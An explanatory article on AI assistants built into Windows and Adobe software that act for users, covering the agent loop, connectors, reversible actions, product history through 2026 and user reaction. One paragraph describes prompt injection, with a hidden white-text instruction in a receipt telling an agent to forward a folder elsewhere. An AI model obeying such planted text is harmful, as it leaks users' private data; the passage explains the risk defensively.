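# AI assistants built into Windows and Adobe software that act for the user

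## What a built-in assistant is and how it acts

A built-in assistant is an AI assistant that comes as part of an operating system or application, rather than as a separately installed product. Examples include Copilot in Microsoft's Windows 11 and the assistants in Adobe's programs for images, video and PDF documents. People type or speak to them in ordinary language. The simplest assistants answer questions. Newer ones also take actions, which are steps that change something outside the conversation, such as moving a file, sending a form or editing an image. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) describes the goal of a computer that can understand a typed or spoken request, see what is on the screen and offer guidance, and act on the user's behalf.

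Suppose someone tells such an assistant, "File the receipts in my Downloads folder by month and email the total to my accountant." This is a dull task that might take 15 minutes by hand, but the assistant has to open private files, decide which ones are receipts, add up the amounts, and email another person.

### Answering, suggesting and acting

An assistant could answer that request by explaining how to make folders, or by reading the receipts and stating the total. It could also suggest a change by showing a list of proposed folders and a draft of the email for the user to accept or reject. Or it could act, by moving the files and sending the email. An answer or a suggestion leaves the user's files and mailbox unchanged until the user does something, but when the assistant acts, the user learns what changed while it is happening or afterwards.

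Many functions that look impressive still only answer the user. Windows search on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's AI-equipped computers, can find a file from a description without its name, but it doesn't move the file. In late 2025, Copilot didn't change Windows settings either. A user who typed "Make my screen easier to read" got a link to the right settings page, and a companion feature highlighted the place to click when the user said "show me how". A year later Nová, in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*, reported that Microsoft planned for Copilot to change settings and move files itself, so the same request would result in a change to the computer.

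Whole products don't fit neatly into these categories, because a single job can mix them. Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that carries out tasks on files and websites, may stop before a sensitive step and request the user's consent, which is called an approval prompt. An assistant that works this way could move the receipts by itself, then show the email as a suggestion for the user to read before it is sent. How much this protects the user depends on whether they read the email.

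### The loop

The assistant uses a language model to interpret the request. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models also take in images, so an assistant can work from a picture of the screen. The model cannot move a file itself, so other software has to read its output and carry out the action.

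OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that runs Codex, the company's programming assistant. Each run of the model produces either a final response to the user or a "tool call", which is text in an agreed format naming a function for the software to run. After a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the end of the model's previous input, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. OpenAI notes that this message may be a question to the user rather than an answer.

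Codex mostly writes and runs code, but the scheme is general. For the receipts it might go like this:

1. The software puts together a starting text. It contains the user's request, standing instructions from the assistant's maker, descriptions of the functions available, and some context, such as today's date or a folder that the user has attached.
2. The model runs on this text and produces a request for a list of the files in Downloads.
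3. The software fetches the list, say sixty file names, and adds it to the text.
4. The model runs again. A name like "scan_0412.pdf" gives nothing away, so the output is now a request for the contents of that file.
5. The contents come back and turn out to be a restaurant bill from April. The next outputs are requests to create an April folder and to move the file there.
6. The software reports that the move succeeded, or that it failed because the folder already holds a file of that name. The model runs again with that report in front of it.
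7. After many such rounds the output is a message to the user saying what happened, and the loop stops.

The assistant does more than run through a list of commands, because it gets the result of each round and can take a failure into account in its next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, calls these results "ground truth" from the environment and treats them as crucial for judging progress. The guide also mentions pausing for human feedback and capping the number of rounds, so that a run that goes wrong does not continue indefinitely.

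The software's report can show that a file moved, but not whether the file was a receipt or whether the amount on it was 43 or 48. An assistant can therefore get the total wrong even when the software reports that every step succeeded.

An AI system that works this way is an agent. It chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, checking the result of each step. Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, in which programmers fix the path beforehand. A workflow for receipts might move every PDF with "receipt" in its name into a folder for the month of its date. It would miss a receipt named "scan_0412.pdf", whereas an agent can open the file and see that it is a receipt. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. Otherwise it advises using the simplest thing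 that works. This advice carries some weight because Anthropic sells the models agents run on.

### Connectors and screen control

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for Windows users, describes the two main ways the functions in the loop can reach other programs.

A connector is a defined set of functions that an assistant can use to call a program or service directly. A mail program's connector, for example, might have a function that sends a message, given an address, a subject and a body. The connectors that Microsoft describes there all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing connectors so that different assistants can use them. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. Before such a standard, the developers of each assistant had to write a separate link to each program.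 MCP standardizes the format and doesn't determine whether a particular call is a good idea.

With screen control, the assistant operates a program as a person does, by reading the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling. To send the accountant's email this way, it would open the mail program, find and click the button for a new message, fill in each field and click "Send", probably checking a fresh picture of the screen as it went. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes agents that do this on Windows, macOS, phones and web browsers. They use the pixels on the screen and the accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers for blind users also use. Screen control can work with programs for which nobody has written a connector. It is also clumsier than using a connector, and Microsoft told its testers in 2025 to expect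 mistakes and trouble with complex interfaces.

### The receipts, step by step

An action is reversible if the user can easily and fully undo its effects. Most steps in the receipts errand are reversible or change nothing.

| Step | What changes | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in Downloads | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Open likely files and read dates and amounts | Nothing on the PC | Nothing to undo on the PC, but any text that went to an online model has already left it |
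| Create a folder for each month | New folders appear | Yes, by deleting them |
| Move each receipt to its folder | Files change place | Yes, if the software kept a record of the old places and overwrote nothing |
| Add up the amounts | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Look up the accountant's address | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Write the email as a draft | A draft appears | Yes, by deleting it |
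| Send the email | The accountant has the message | No |

The last step, emailing the accountant, is the only one the user cannot undo, and it depends on nearly every step before it. If the assistant overlooks a receipt, the user can move the file later and email a correction, but the accountant will already have received the wrong figure.

The filing half of the errand is close to what Microsoft has shown in public. TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site Windows Latest, describes a demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026. Copilot was asked to find analysts' reports in Downloads and put them in a folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, for sharing. After getting permission for the session, it searched both places, created a folder named "Analyst Reports" and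 moved eight PDFs into it one by one. The file names did not identify them as analysts' reports, so Copilot had to read the documents. At the end, the screen showed a list of the moves and a button to undo them. A company's demonstration of its own product shows that the feature can work, but is very little evidence of how often it does. This one also left out the hard part of the errand, sending the email.

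Reading files is risky because the software adds whatever it fetches to the same text that holds the user's request, so the model may treat the contents of a stranger's PDF like the user's own words. Prompt injection is text or images in a file or web page that the assistant mistakes for instructions from its user. For example, one of the "receipts" might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the whole folder to another address. An assistant that could only summarise the receipt would probably give a strange summary, but one that can also send email might send the folder. Microsoft calls this kind of attack cross-prompt injection, and warns that malicious content in documents or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or the installation of malware.

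### What being built in changes

How far a mistake can spread depends partly on whether the assistant is built into an application or the operating system. An assistant in an application uses that application's tools on its documents, so one in a photo editor can ruin the open picture, but usually not much else. An assistant in the operating system can reach many programs. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of research on such systems, defines them as agents that use a computer or phone through the environments and interfaces its operating system provides. On Windows, the 2025 test version of Copilot Actions could use the programs available to all users of the PC. With permission, it could also read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The receipts errand needs this kind of access because it involves a folder, a set of PDFs and a mailbox.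 A mail program's own assistant could write the email, but somebody would have to give it the total.

The distinction between built-in and separate assistants is not always clear. For example, Microsoft has previewed a command in File Explorer, the Windows file manager, that turns a document into a website. The command sends the document to Manus, an agent that is not part of Windows, which builds the site.

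Built-in assistants can also reach people who did not go looking for them. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Copilot Actions begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025) describes how testers received Copilot Actions in a new version of the Copilot app through the Microsoft Store. Someone who had the app for asking questions could find a "Take Action" option in it after an update. Microsoft left the underlying Windows setting off by default, and only an administrator of the PC could turn it on. The setting then applied to everyone who used that PC, so one member of a household could turn it on for the rest.

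A built-in assistant can also reach more of the user's data than a separate chatbot can. A person who uses a chatbot in a browser generally has to copy text into it or upload files one at a time. As Anthropic notes, copying is slow and can leave out something important, but it also limits the chatbot to what the user chose to share. A built-in assistant runs where the user's files already are and, if the user agrees, can connect to accounts where the user has already signed in. By late 2025, Microsoft let testers link Copilot to Outlook, Gmail, Google Drive and both companies' calendars and contacts. Once linked, Copilot can find the accountant's address from a name, but it can also search the rest of the mailbox.

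The company that makes the assistant often makes its safeguards as well. *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) reports that at an event in October 2026, Microsoft promised new Copilot features "in the coming months" while presenting Windows as the most secure platform for agents. Microsoft's reasoning, given in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, is that agents can run around the clock and act across systems, often with nobody watching each step, so the operating system itself has to contain them and record which agent did what. This reasoning has merit because a limit enforced by Windows can hold whatever text the model produces, while one written into the model's instructions may not.

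Microsoft wants people to use Copilot and also decides how often Copilot should interrupt them, so its public descriptions of the safeguards deserve a careful reading. The 2025 support page lists as a goal that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. Further down, the same page explains how to set an agent's access to the six folders to "Allow Always".

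## How acting assistants spread through Windows, Office and Adobe software

Microsoft put assistants into its software long before it had language models to run them. The Office Assistant, usually a cartoon paperclip, arrived with Office 97 and popped up to offer help with documents until Microsoft dropped it from Office 2007. Cortana, a voice assistant that could set reminders or look things up, came to PCs with Windows 10 in 2015. Microsoft discontinued it on Windows in 2023. That September, Microsoft launched the first Copilot for Windows, which combined several separate Copilot assistants. In *Microsoft's unified Copilot is coming to Windows, Edge, and everywhere else*, Edwards quoted the promise that it would be "available when you need it and out of the way when you don't". Users later complained that it got in the way.

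### The rise and probable end of Copilot Actions

Copilot Actions began on the web. From May 2025 it could do tasks such as booking a restaurant table, according to Wccftech's *Microsoft Responds To Google's Search App For Windows*. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a version that would work on files on a user's PC, and on November 17 it began sending it to Windows Insiders, people who sign up to test unfinished features. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggests using it to sort holiday photos, tidy the Downloads folder, convert files or pull information out of a PDF. Microsoft said it would start with a narrow set of uses, and it left out testers in the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

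Microsoft warned that in the test version, a PC would not go to sleep while a Copilot conversation was open. Users shutting down might also see a warning that someone else was still using the computer, presumably because the agent worked under its own Windows account. A later update let Copilot edit text while the user shared the screen with it, and Microsoft again limited this to Insiders outside the European Economic Area.

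Microsoft has probably withdrawn Copilot Actions since then. The feature belonged to Copilot Labs, a program for early experiments. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, users lose Labs and its experiments when their accounts move to the updated Copilot. The moves began on August 18, 2026, and happen in batches, so there is no single end date. The notice doesn't mention Copilot Actions by name, and Microsoft could have moved the feature out of Labs beforehand. But in October 2026 the company said Copilot would gain the ability to move files in the coming months, which would be a strange promise if Copilot Actions were still available.

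Microsoft offered no direct replacement either. It pointed Labs users to Frontier, its early access program, and to a site called MAI Playground, but warned that the features there might differ. The file features it promised in October would do much the same job as Copilot Actions, but Microsoft plans them for Copilot+ PCs, so some people who tested the 2025 version would need a new computer.

Microsoft's overlapping names make all this harder to follow. Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft also retired several "Copilot actions" from File Explorer's right-click menu and replaced them with a single "Ask Copilot" command. The retired actions were shortcuts for files stored on OneDrive and were unrelated to the agent. Microsoft had also used the name "Ask Copilot" for a Windows taskbar search box, which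 it switched off in August.

### Tasks, Cowork and the new Copilot app

While Copilot Actions was still in testing, Microsoft began developing agents that do most of their work away from the user's PC. Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* (2026) introduced one in February 2026, as a research preview for a small group with a waitlist for everyone else. Copilot Tasks has its own computer and browser, and it can repeat a job on a schedule. Microsoft's examples included unsubscribing from promotional email every evening, and watching hotel prices and rebooking when they fall. Microsoft designed the agent to get consent before spending money or sending a message. Seven months after introducing Copilot Tasks, the company announced an agent called Autopilot.

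Copilot Cowork was the first of these agents to become a regular product for businesses. It takes on work that can last for hours or days in Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel and the user's calendar, and it shows each action so that the user can review and approve steps. It was released worldwide in June 2026 after a three-month preview (Windows Report, *Copilot Cowork is Now Available to All Microsoft 365 Copilot Users*). Besides the license, customers pay separately for the Copilot Credits that Cowork uses, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Employers therefore have a financial reason to limit how much their staff delegate.

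In August Microsoft began to merge its consumer and business Copilot apps. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, described this as the start of a "super app" for chat, coding and autonomous work, meant to help Microsoft compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the merger, people can still chat, create images and upload files for free, up to a limit, but Microsoft directs anyone who wants to use agents or delegate complex, multi-step jobs to a Microsoft 365 subscription.

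Microsoft presented the finished design on September 25, 2026. *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, a copy of the company's post, describes the three parts:

- Home combines ordinary chat with Cowork. It also includes Office in Copilot, which lets people create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without leaving the Copilot app.
- Code is for people who want to build their own software tools, and uses the same technology as GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers.
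- Autopilot is an agent that keeps working when the user is away.

Users currently choose whether to chat with Copilot or delegate a task to it, but Microsoft plans to have Copilot make that choice. Users would describe what they need, and Copilot would send the request to Chat, Cowork or Code. This is convenient, but Copilot could start a task when the user only wanted an answer.

At first, hardly anyone could use the new parts. Microsoft promised to release Home and Code to Frontier members "in the coming weeks" and to offer Autopilot in a private preview, which is open only to customers it selects.

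### Hybrid intelligence and the Ignite count

The September announcement was mostly about office work, but on October 7, 2026, Microsoft presented a plan for the PC itself, called "hybrid intelligence". Some AI models would run on the user's computer and others on Microsoft's servers, depending on how demanding the task was. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, gives the company's example of Copilot gathering the files needed for a tax return from different parts of a laptop, without going online. Microsoft argued that this would be cheaper and faster. Besides being able to move files and change settings, Copilot would get access to information about the user's recent activity, according to Nová.

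Some of the supporting work was further along than the Copilot features, which were still months away. Chen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, reported that on the day of the announcement Insiders began receiving a rebuilt Windows Search that accepts thousands of commands in plain language. Chen also reported that execution containers, which limit what an agent can reach, were already generally available on Windows 11. The file sorting that Microsoft showed at Ignite in November was still only a demonstration.

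Ignite is where the gap between announcing and releasing is easiest to measure, because somebody counted. For Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), the independent news site went through Microsoft's official list of 59 announcements and found 215 separate features in it. On the day of the count, November 18, they stood as follows:

| Status | Features |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 76 |
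| Available at extra cost | 8 |
| In preview, or limited to Frontier | 109 |
| Promised for a stated date | 8 |
| Announced without a date | 14 |

So 35% were generally available, or 39% with the ones that cost extra. Splitting the announcements differently might give another total, but it is hard to see how that would turn a third into a large majority. Of the 76, 51 were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and other platforms for developers. People who mainly use Word and Excel got Office in Copilot and the new Home, both of which Microsoft had already announced. Most of the tools that companies would use to control agents were still in preview, which seems a good reason to wait before giving agents much to do.

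### Adobe's path from plan to release

In April 2025, Adobe set out its plan for agents in its creative software. An assistant for Photoshop followed in March 2026, and the Firefly AI Assistant followed in April. Firefly is Adobe's service for making images, video and sound with AI. Its assistant can use tools from several Adobe programs in one conversation, so a person can describe the result they want without knowing which program would produce it.

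The largest expansion came on June 18, 2026, when Adobe released assistants as public betas in five applications: Photoshop, Premiere for video editing, Illustrator for drawing, InDesign for page layout and Frame.io for reviewing footage with colleagues (Adobe, 2026). Much of the work Adobe described was tedious. In Premiere, the assistant could rename clips in batches and sort them into bins, and in Illustrator it could make 50 versions of a file from the rows of a spreadsheet. After Effects, which is for motion graphics, had an assistant only in private beta.

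By November, Adobe's Creative Agent, the system behind these assistants, had also reached After Effects. At its annual conference, Adobe MAX, Adobe (2026) announced that the agent was "now available" in After Effects, Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io. Adobe still labelled several new Firefly tools as betas. In Premiere, the agent could now adjust color and exposure across a whole sequence of clips at once.

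Adobe has also previewed, but not released, local MCP connectors that would let other companies' agents work directly in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects, on project files on the user's own computer. An agent that also had access to Google Drive and Slack could fetch a brief, edit the project and send the result to colleagues, which would bring its reach closer to that of an operating system's assistant.

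The public record suggests that Adobe got from plan to working product more smoothly than Microsoft did in getting Copilot to work with files on the PC. Adobe may have had the easier problem, because it controls both the assistant and the program it operates, and each of its assistants handles one kind of document. Copilot has to handle whatever files people keep on their computers.

### What people could use in December 2026

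The table covers the main assistants that act, along with the two new parts of the Copilot app that reached ordinary Office users. "Preview" and "beta" mean the maker is still testing the feature and may change or remove it.

| Feature | Status | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork | Generally available since June 2026 | Organizations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which pay extra for use |
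| Home and Office in Copilot | Generally available since November 2026 | Microsoft 365 users, depending on their license |
| Copilot Code | Preview, with general release due in December | Frontier members, and some Windows Insiders in the US and Canada |
| Autopilot | Preview | Customers in Frontier, some of whom may need another license |
| Copilot moving local files and changing settings | Announced for "the coming months" | Owners of Copilot+ PCs, once Microsoft releases it |
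| Copilot Actions for local files | Probably withdrawn from August 2026 | Nobody whose account has moved to the new Copilot, if the withdrawal is as it appears |
| Adobe's agent in Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign, After Effects and Frame.io | Available since November 2026 | Users of those applications |
| Photoshop's assistant | Public beta in June 2026 | Photoshop users |
| Firefly's assistant | Beta in June 2026 | Users of the Firefly web app |
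| Connectors for other companies' agents in Adobe programs | Previewed in November 2026 | Nobody yet |

Copilot Code became available to consumers in preview on December 4, 2026, but only to a narrow group. According to Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview*, users must be Windows Insiders, live in the United States or Canada, and pay for Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro.

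Apple and Google have taken other approaches. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its assistant Siri that would act inside apps through functions defined in advance by the apps' developers, which is much closer to using connectors than to controlling the screen. It postponed those features in March 2025. Like Microsoft, it had promised an acting assistant well before it could deliver one. Google started with the browser. In January 2026 it began offering paying subscribers in the United States a Chrome feature that uses websites by clicking and typing. A browser agent can work on both Windows PCs and Macs, but it can't do tasks outside the browser, such as tidying the Downloads folder.

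### How many people use them

The best available figures are for licenses, called seats, which each cover one person. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* reports 15 million paid Copilot seats out of roughly 450 million Microsoft 365 seats. Microsoft gave the 15 million figure in January 2026, and by its July earnings report the number had passed 30 million, according to Herrera. If the total stayed near 450 million, about 7% of seats then included paid Copilot.

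The low share is weak evidence of what users think of Copilot, because employers buy most of these seats and many workers never get to choose. The Next Web takes it as a sign that most users either don't find Copilot useful enough to pay for or prefer to avoid it, which may be true. The doubling is also weak evidence of what workers want, because a company can buy a thousand seats and find that only two hundred people open the program, and they may only want meeting summaries. Paid seats don't measure access to Cowork either, because there is a separate charge for using it.

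In June 2026, Adobe, which sells creative AI tools, cited a survey of more than 16,000 creators around the world. In it, 75% described creative AI as integrated into their work or essential to it, and 85% said the final creative decision should always remain theirs. The 75% figure covers creative AI of every kind, including tools that generate a picture from a sentence, so it doesn't show how many creators let an assistant edit their files. Adobe also says its tools now reach "hundreds of millions of people" through ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and similar services. That figure describes the audience of those services, most of whom may never use an Adobe tool.

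None of these figures measures how many people have used an assistant for a task that changes something, or how many have done so more than once. Repeat use would be the more useful measure, because many people try a new feature once. For now, claims that people have embraced or rejected acting assistants rest mostly on sales and online posts.

### The reaction to an "agentic OS"

Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote on X that "Windows is evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system built to run agents. The online response in November 2025, recorded in Slashdot's *Microsoft Executives Discuss How AI Will Change Windows, Programming -- and Society*, was mostly hostile. Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager at Uber, saw no reason for software engineers to choose Windows if it went in this direction, because they want control over their operating system. He recommended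 Mac or Linux.

Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, were blunter. One already wanted the operating system to stop doing things without being asked, and couldn't imagine wanting it to be agentic. Others complained about advertising and surveillance, or joked that an agent might finally be able to turn off OneDrive after every update. Several said they had moved to Linux. Slashdot's readers are far from typical Windows users, and many disliked Microsoft long before Copilot. Still, the complaint about software that acts unasked is a reasonable one to make about an agent, however well the agent works.

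Davuluri replied to Orosz that Microsoft cared deeply about developers and knew it had work to do in areas such as inconsistent dialog boxes and the experience of advanced users. He also disabled replies to his original post, which some people took as an attempt to shut out criticism. Orosz had objected to losing control of Windows, but Davuluri's answer was about its quality. A few days later, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) presented Windows as a way for people to "easily, securely and confidently leverage the full power of AI".

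Microsoft responded more fully in 2026. On March 20 Davuluri published a "commitment to Windows quality", which promised fewer disruptions. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) calls the post a peace offering and reports that by May Microsoft had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Photos and the screenshot app Snipping Tool, and the Copilot logo from Notepad. Microsoft dropped older plans too, including one from 2024 to add Copilot's suggestions to Windows notifications, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly scraps plans to bring Copilot to notifications and settings*. A spokesperson said only that features may change or disappear as the company gathers input from customers. Microsoft also began letting people uninstall Copilot.

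Microsoft switched off the Ask Copilot box on the taskbar in August, citing user feedback, but it was also merging its Copilot apps at the time. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* notes that the company didn't say what the feedback was and called the removal temporary. Not every retreat should therefore be credited to the backlash.

Most of these changes made Copilot less visible, which answers the complaint that it was everywhere, but they did little to slow the work on agents. In a 2026 interview with GeekWire, Davuluri said that "the user of Windows going forward will continue to be users", but that Windows would also add "agentic workloads". His team was starting with the parts that people don't see, such as how Windows identifies an agent and keeps it contained. In GeekWire's reading, he had changed how he talked about the direction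 of Windows but not the direction itself. By October his phrase was "the OS for hybrid intelligence", as Millward reported.

Objections continued despite the new phrase. That month, *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*, an article on a French site for software developers, reported that system administrators were furious at the prospect of Copilot working freely in the Windows file system. Administrators have to restore the files if an agent moves or deletes the wrong ones.

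## From a spoken or typed command to a plan

Before an assistant can move a file or change a setting, software has to turn the user's words into instructions a computer can carry out. "Turn on Bluetooth" becomes a single function call, while the receipts errand requires a plan with many steps and some decisions the user never mentioned.

### How "Hey Copilot" listens

A user can start a spoken conversation by saying "Hey Copilot", but only after turning the feature on in the Copilot app. While the app is running, even in the background, a small program on the PC listens for that phrase. It keeps ten seconds of sound in memory, which Microsoft says is never recorded or stored. When the program detects the phrase, Copilot opens a voice chat and sends any audio after that point to Microsoft's voice service. The program can detect the phrase offline, but Copilot can't answer without an internet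 connection.

Windows shows the microphone as in use the whole time the program is waiting for the phrase, so the icon doesn't show whether any audio is going to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Hey Copilot begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025) tells users to look for the voice chat's own interface instead. The chat closes when the user dismisses it or after a minute of silence. Background noise can keep it open, so a television might keep audio going to Microsoft after the user has stopped talking. Microsoft also warns that variations in language and accent can start a voice chat unintentionally.

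A speech recognition model typically turns speech into text by cutting the audio into very short slices, estimating which sounds or pieces of words they contain, and picking a likely sequence of words. Neighboring words help it choose between alternatives that sound the same. Some newer models take in audio directly and don't need a separate transcript.

Microsoft says it stores no audio from either side of the conversation. However, when Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot just got even smarter* tested the wake phrase, the app saved text versions of the conversations in its history, where the user could read or delete them. Someone who asks aloud about a medical bill may therefore leave a written record of the question.

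### Short commands in the search box

People who would rather type can use the search box on the taskbar. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft just changed what Windows Search can do on Windows 11*, describes how the rebuilt Windows Search responds to phrases such as "switch to dark mode" or "turn on Bluetooth" with a control that makes the change right there. It can also adjust the volume, minimize every window or arrange windows side by side. It is better at recognizing typos and synonyms, so users don't need to know what Microsoft calls a setting.

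Unlike many of Microsoft's AI features, these commands don't need a Copilot+ PC, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11's new Search experience raises big questions*. *New Windows Search Experience With Inline Actions Comes to Release Preview Insiders* (Giret, 2026) reports that by November 13, 2026, about five weeks after testing began, they were in the Release Preview channel, normally the last stage of testing before general release.

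Copilot is separate from Windows Search, but Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year* reports that users will soon have the option to add it to the Search box. The discontinued Ask Copilot box had no option to turn Copilot off, but Microsoft said that finding a file through the box didn't give Copilot access to the file's contents.

Most of these commands are easy to reverse. For example, someone who turns on dark mode by mistake can turn it off again. But Microsoft also plans to let people send text messages from the search box through a connected phone. A wrong match would matter much more there than it does for Bluetooth, because a sent text can't always be taken back.

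### Mu, a small model for settings

Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model and how it enabled the agent* (2025) describes Mu, the model behind an agent in the Windows Settings app. Testers with Copilot+ PCs could use the agent by June 2025. Mu turns a request in ordinary words into a call to a function that changes a setting. It has 330 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a tenth as many as Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model.

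Mu runs entirely on the PC's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for AI calculations. Its encoder processes the request once, converting it into a numerical representation, and its decoder generates the function call from that representation. Many language models have only a decoder, which processes the request and its own growing output as one long sequence. Compared with a decoder-only model of similar size on a Qualcomm NPU, Mu's design cut the wait for the first token by about 47% and then produced tokens 4.7 times as fast. Microsoft put roughly two thirds of the parameters in the encoder, which makes sense for a job where understanding the request is harder than writing the short answer.

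The training had several stages:

1. Microsoft trained Mu on hundreds of billions of tokens of educational text, to teach it language and some facts about the world.
2. It then used its larger Phi models to teach Mu some of what they had learned, a technique called distillation.
3. For the settings agent, it trained Mu on 3.6 million examples, 1,300 times as many as in its first attempt, and went from about 50 settings to hundreds. It labelled examples automatically, varied the phrasing and added deliberate noise.
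4. Finally, it converted Mu's numbers to less precise 8-bit and 16-bit integers, which take up less memory.

The finished agent responded in under half a second, but Mu gave up some accuracy for that speed. On the settings task, Mu scored 0.738 and a similarly trained Phi scored 0.815. Microsoft calls the two "nearly comparable". If those scores are the share of requests matched correctly, Mu got about 26 in 100 wrong and Phi about 18, so Mu made roughly 40% more mistakes. Phi had met Microsoft's goals for precision but was too slow for a search box. Microsoft says the final Mu also met its quality objectives, but doesn't give the target figures.

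I would not want that error rate in a system that sends email.

 For settings it is easier to accept, because Microsoft limited the agent to changes that the user can undo.

Microsoft later extended the idea in an October 2025 test version of Windows 11, which let people change recently modified settings directly from a list of recommendations (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.6780 (Dev Channel)*, 2025). The new Windows Search brought similar commands to the taskbar a year later.

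### Planning an open request

Filing the receipts takes more than matching a phrase to a setting, because no single function does the whole task and the right steps depend on what is in the folder. A large model has to plan the steps, either by listing them at the start or by choosing them one at a time in the loop. A list lets the user object to a step, such as "sort the files by download date", before any files move. But the model can't determine which months need folders until it has read the receipts, so it has to be able to revise the list.

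The quality of the plan depends heavily on what the software gives the model besides the request. At Microsoft's October 2026 event, chief executive Satya Nadella argued that a model doesn't do much alone and also needs context, memory and a set of possible actions, with a layer of software to bring them together (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*).

Some of that context can come from the screen. With the user's permission, Copilot Vision can analyze a shared app or the whole desktop, so the user can say "this chart" without describing it. When someone shares a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file, Vision can also read the parts that aren't on the screen. The user doesn't have to flip through the slides, but someone who wants help with slide 3 may not realize they have also shared the salary figures on slide 40.

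Files and recent activity are another source. Microsoft's *Previewing Improved Windows Search on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2025) explains that Windows supplements its ordinary index with a semantic one on these PCs. A semantic index represents what a file is about, so a search can find it even when the words don't match. Microsoft's *Role-based scenarios* describes a marketing manager who types "latest campaign presentation" and gets the most recent and relevant files, based on activity and context. That is usually a sensible guess, but it could be wrong if the manager had opened last year's presentation that morning to copy a slide.

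### What leaves the PC

Under Microsoft's plan for hybrid intelligence, some of Copilot's tasks run on the PC and others go to the cloud. GitHub, the programming company that Microsoft owns, made HydraFusion, the system that routes the tasks. Millward reported that Microsoft would release an experimental preview in October 2026.

What leaves the computer varies with the feature:

| What the user does | Where the work happens | What leaves the PC |
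|---|---|---|
| Leaves "Hey Copilot" switched on | On the PC | No audio, until the program detects the phrase |
| Speaks after the wake phrase | Microsoft's voice service | Audio from the phrase onwards |
| Asks Mu to change a setting | On the PC's NPU | Nothing needs to leave for Mu to interpret the request |
| Looks up the weather in Windows Search | On the PC and online | At least the search words |
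| Gives Copilot an open task under hybrid intelligence | On the PC, in the cloud or both | Whatever the cloud model receives |

The hybrid designs in the last row can differ widely in how much data they send online. For the receipts, a model on the PC could read every document and send only a list of dates and amounts to a larger model online. Or the software could send the full text, including the user's home address, the last digits of a bank card and the name of a clinic. The user would probably see the same folders either way.

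*Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* describes running work "in the right place for each task" and making users' tokens go further. Those aims can conflict with privacy, because a hard task may also involve private information. For example, a small model might pass a disorganized set of medical receipts to a bigger one. Permission to use "recent activity" doesn't resolve the conflict unless the user also knows which parts of that activity can go online.

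### What the user didn't say

A human assistant new to the job would have several questions about the instruction "File the receipts in my Downloads folder by month and email the total to my accountant," though someone who had done it before would probably have none.

The first question is which date counts. A hotel bill can show a booking in March, a stay in April and a payment in May, while the file dates from June, when the user downloaded it. The right choice may depend on how the user keeps accounts. Even a clearly printed date can be ambiguous, since 04/05/2026 is April 5 in the United States and May 4 in Britain. "By month" also doesn't specify whether receipts from April 2025 and April 2026 belong in the same folder.

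"My accountant" could match a current accountant, a former one, or a colleague in the accounts department. The user might contact the colleague most often, but the colleague should not see the user's private spending.

Duplicate expenses can be hard to identify. The same PDF may appear twice because the user downloaded it twice. A scan and an emailed copy of one receipt are different files but record the same expense. But two train tickets with the same date and price may be for two separate journeys.

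Suppose the folder contains a $310 hotel bill, a $48 restaurant bill saved twice, and two $12 train tickets bought on the same day. The correct total for April is $382 if the hotel stay belongs to that month. An assistant that counted every file would get $430. One that kept only one file for each date and amount would get $370, and one that put the hotel bill in March would get $72. The addition is correct in each case, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

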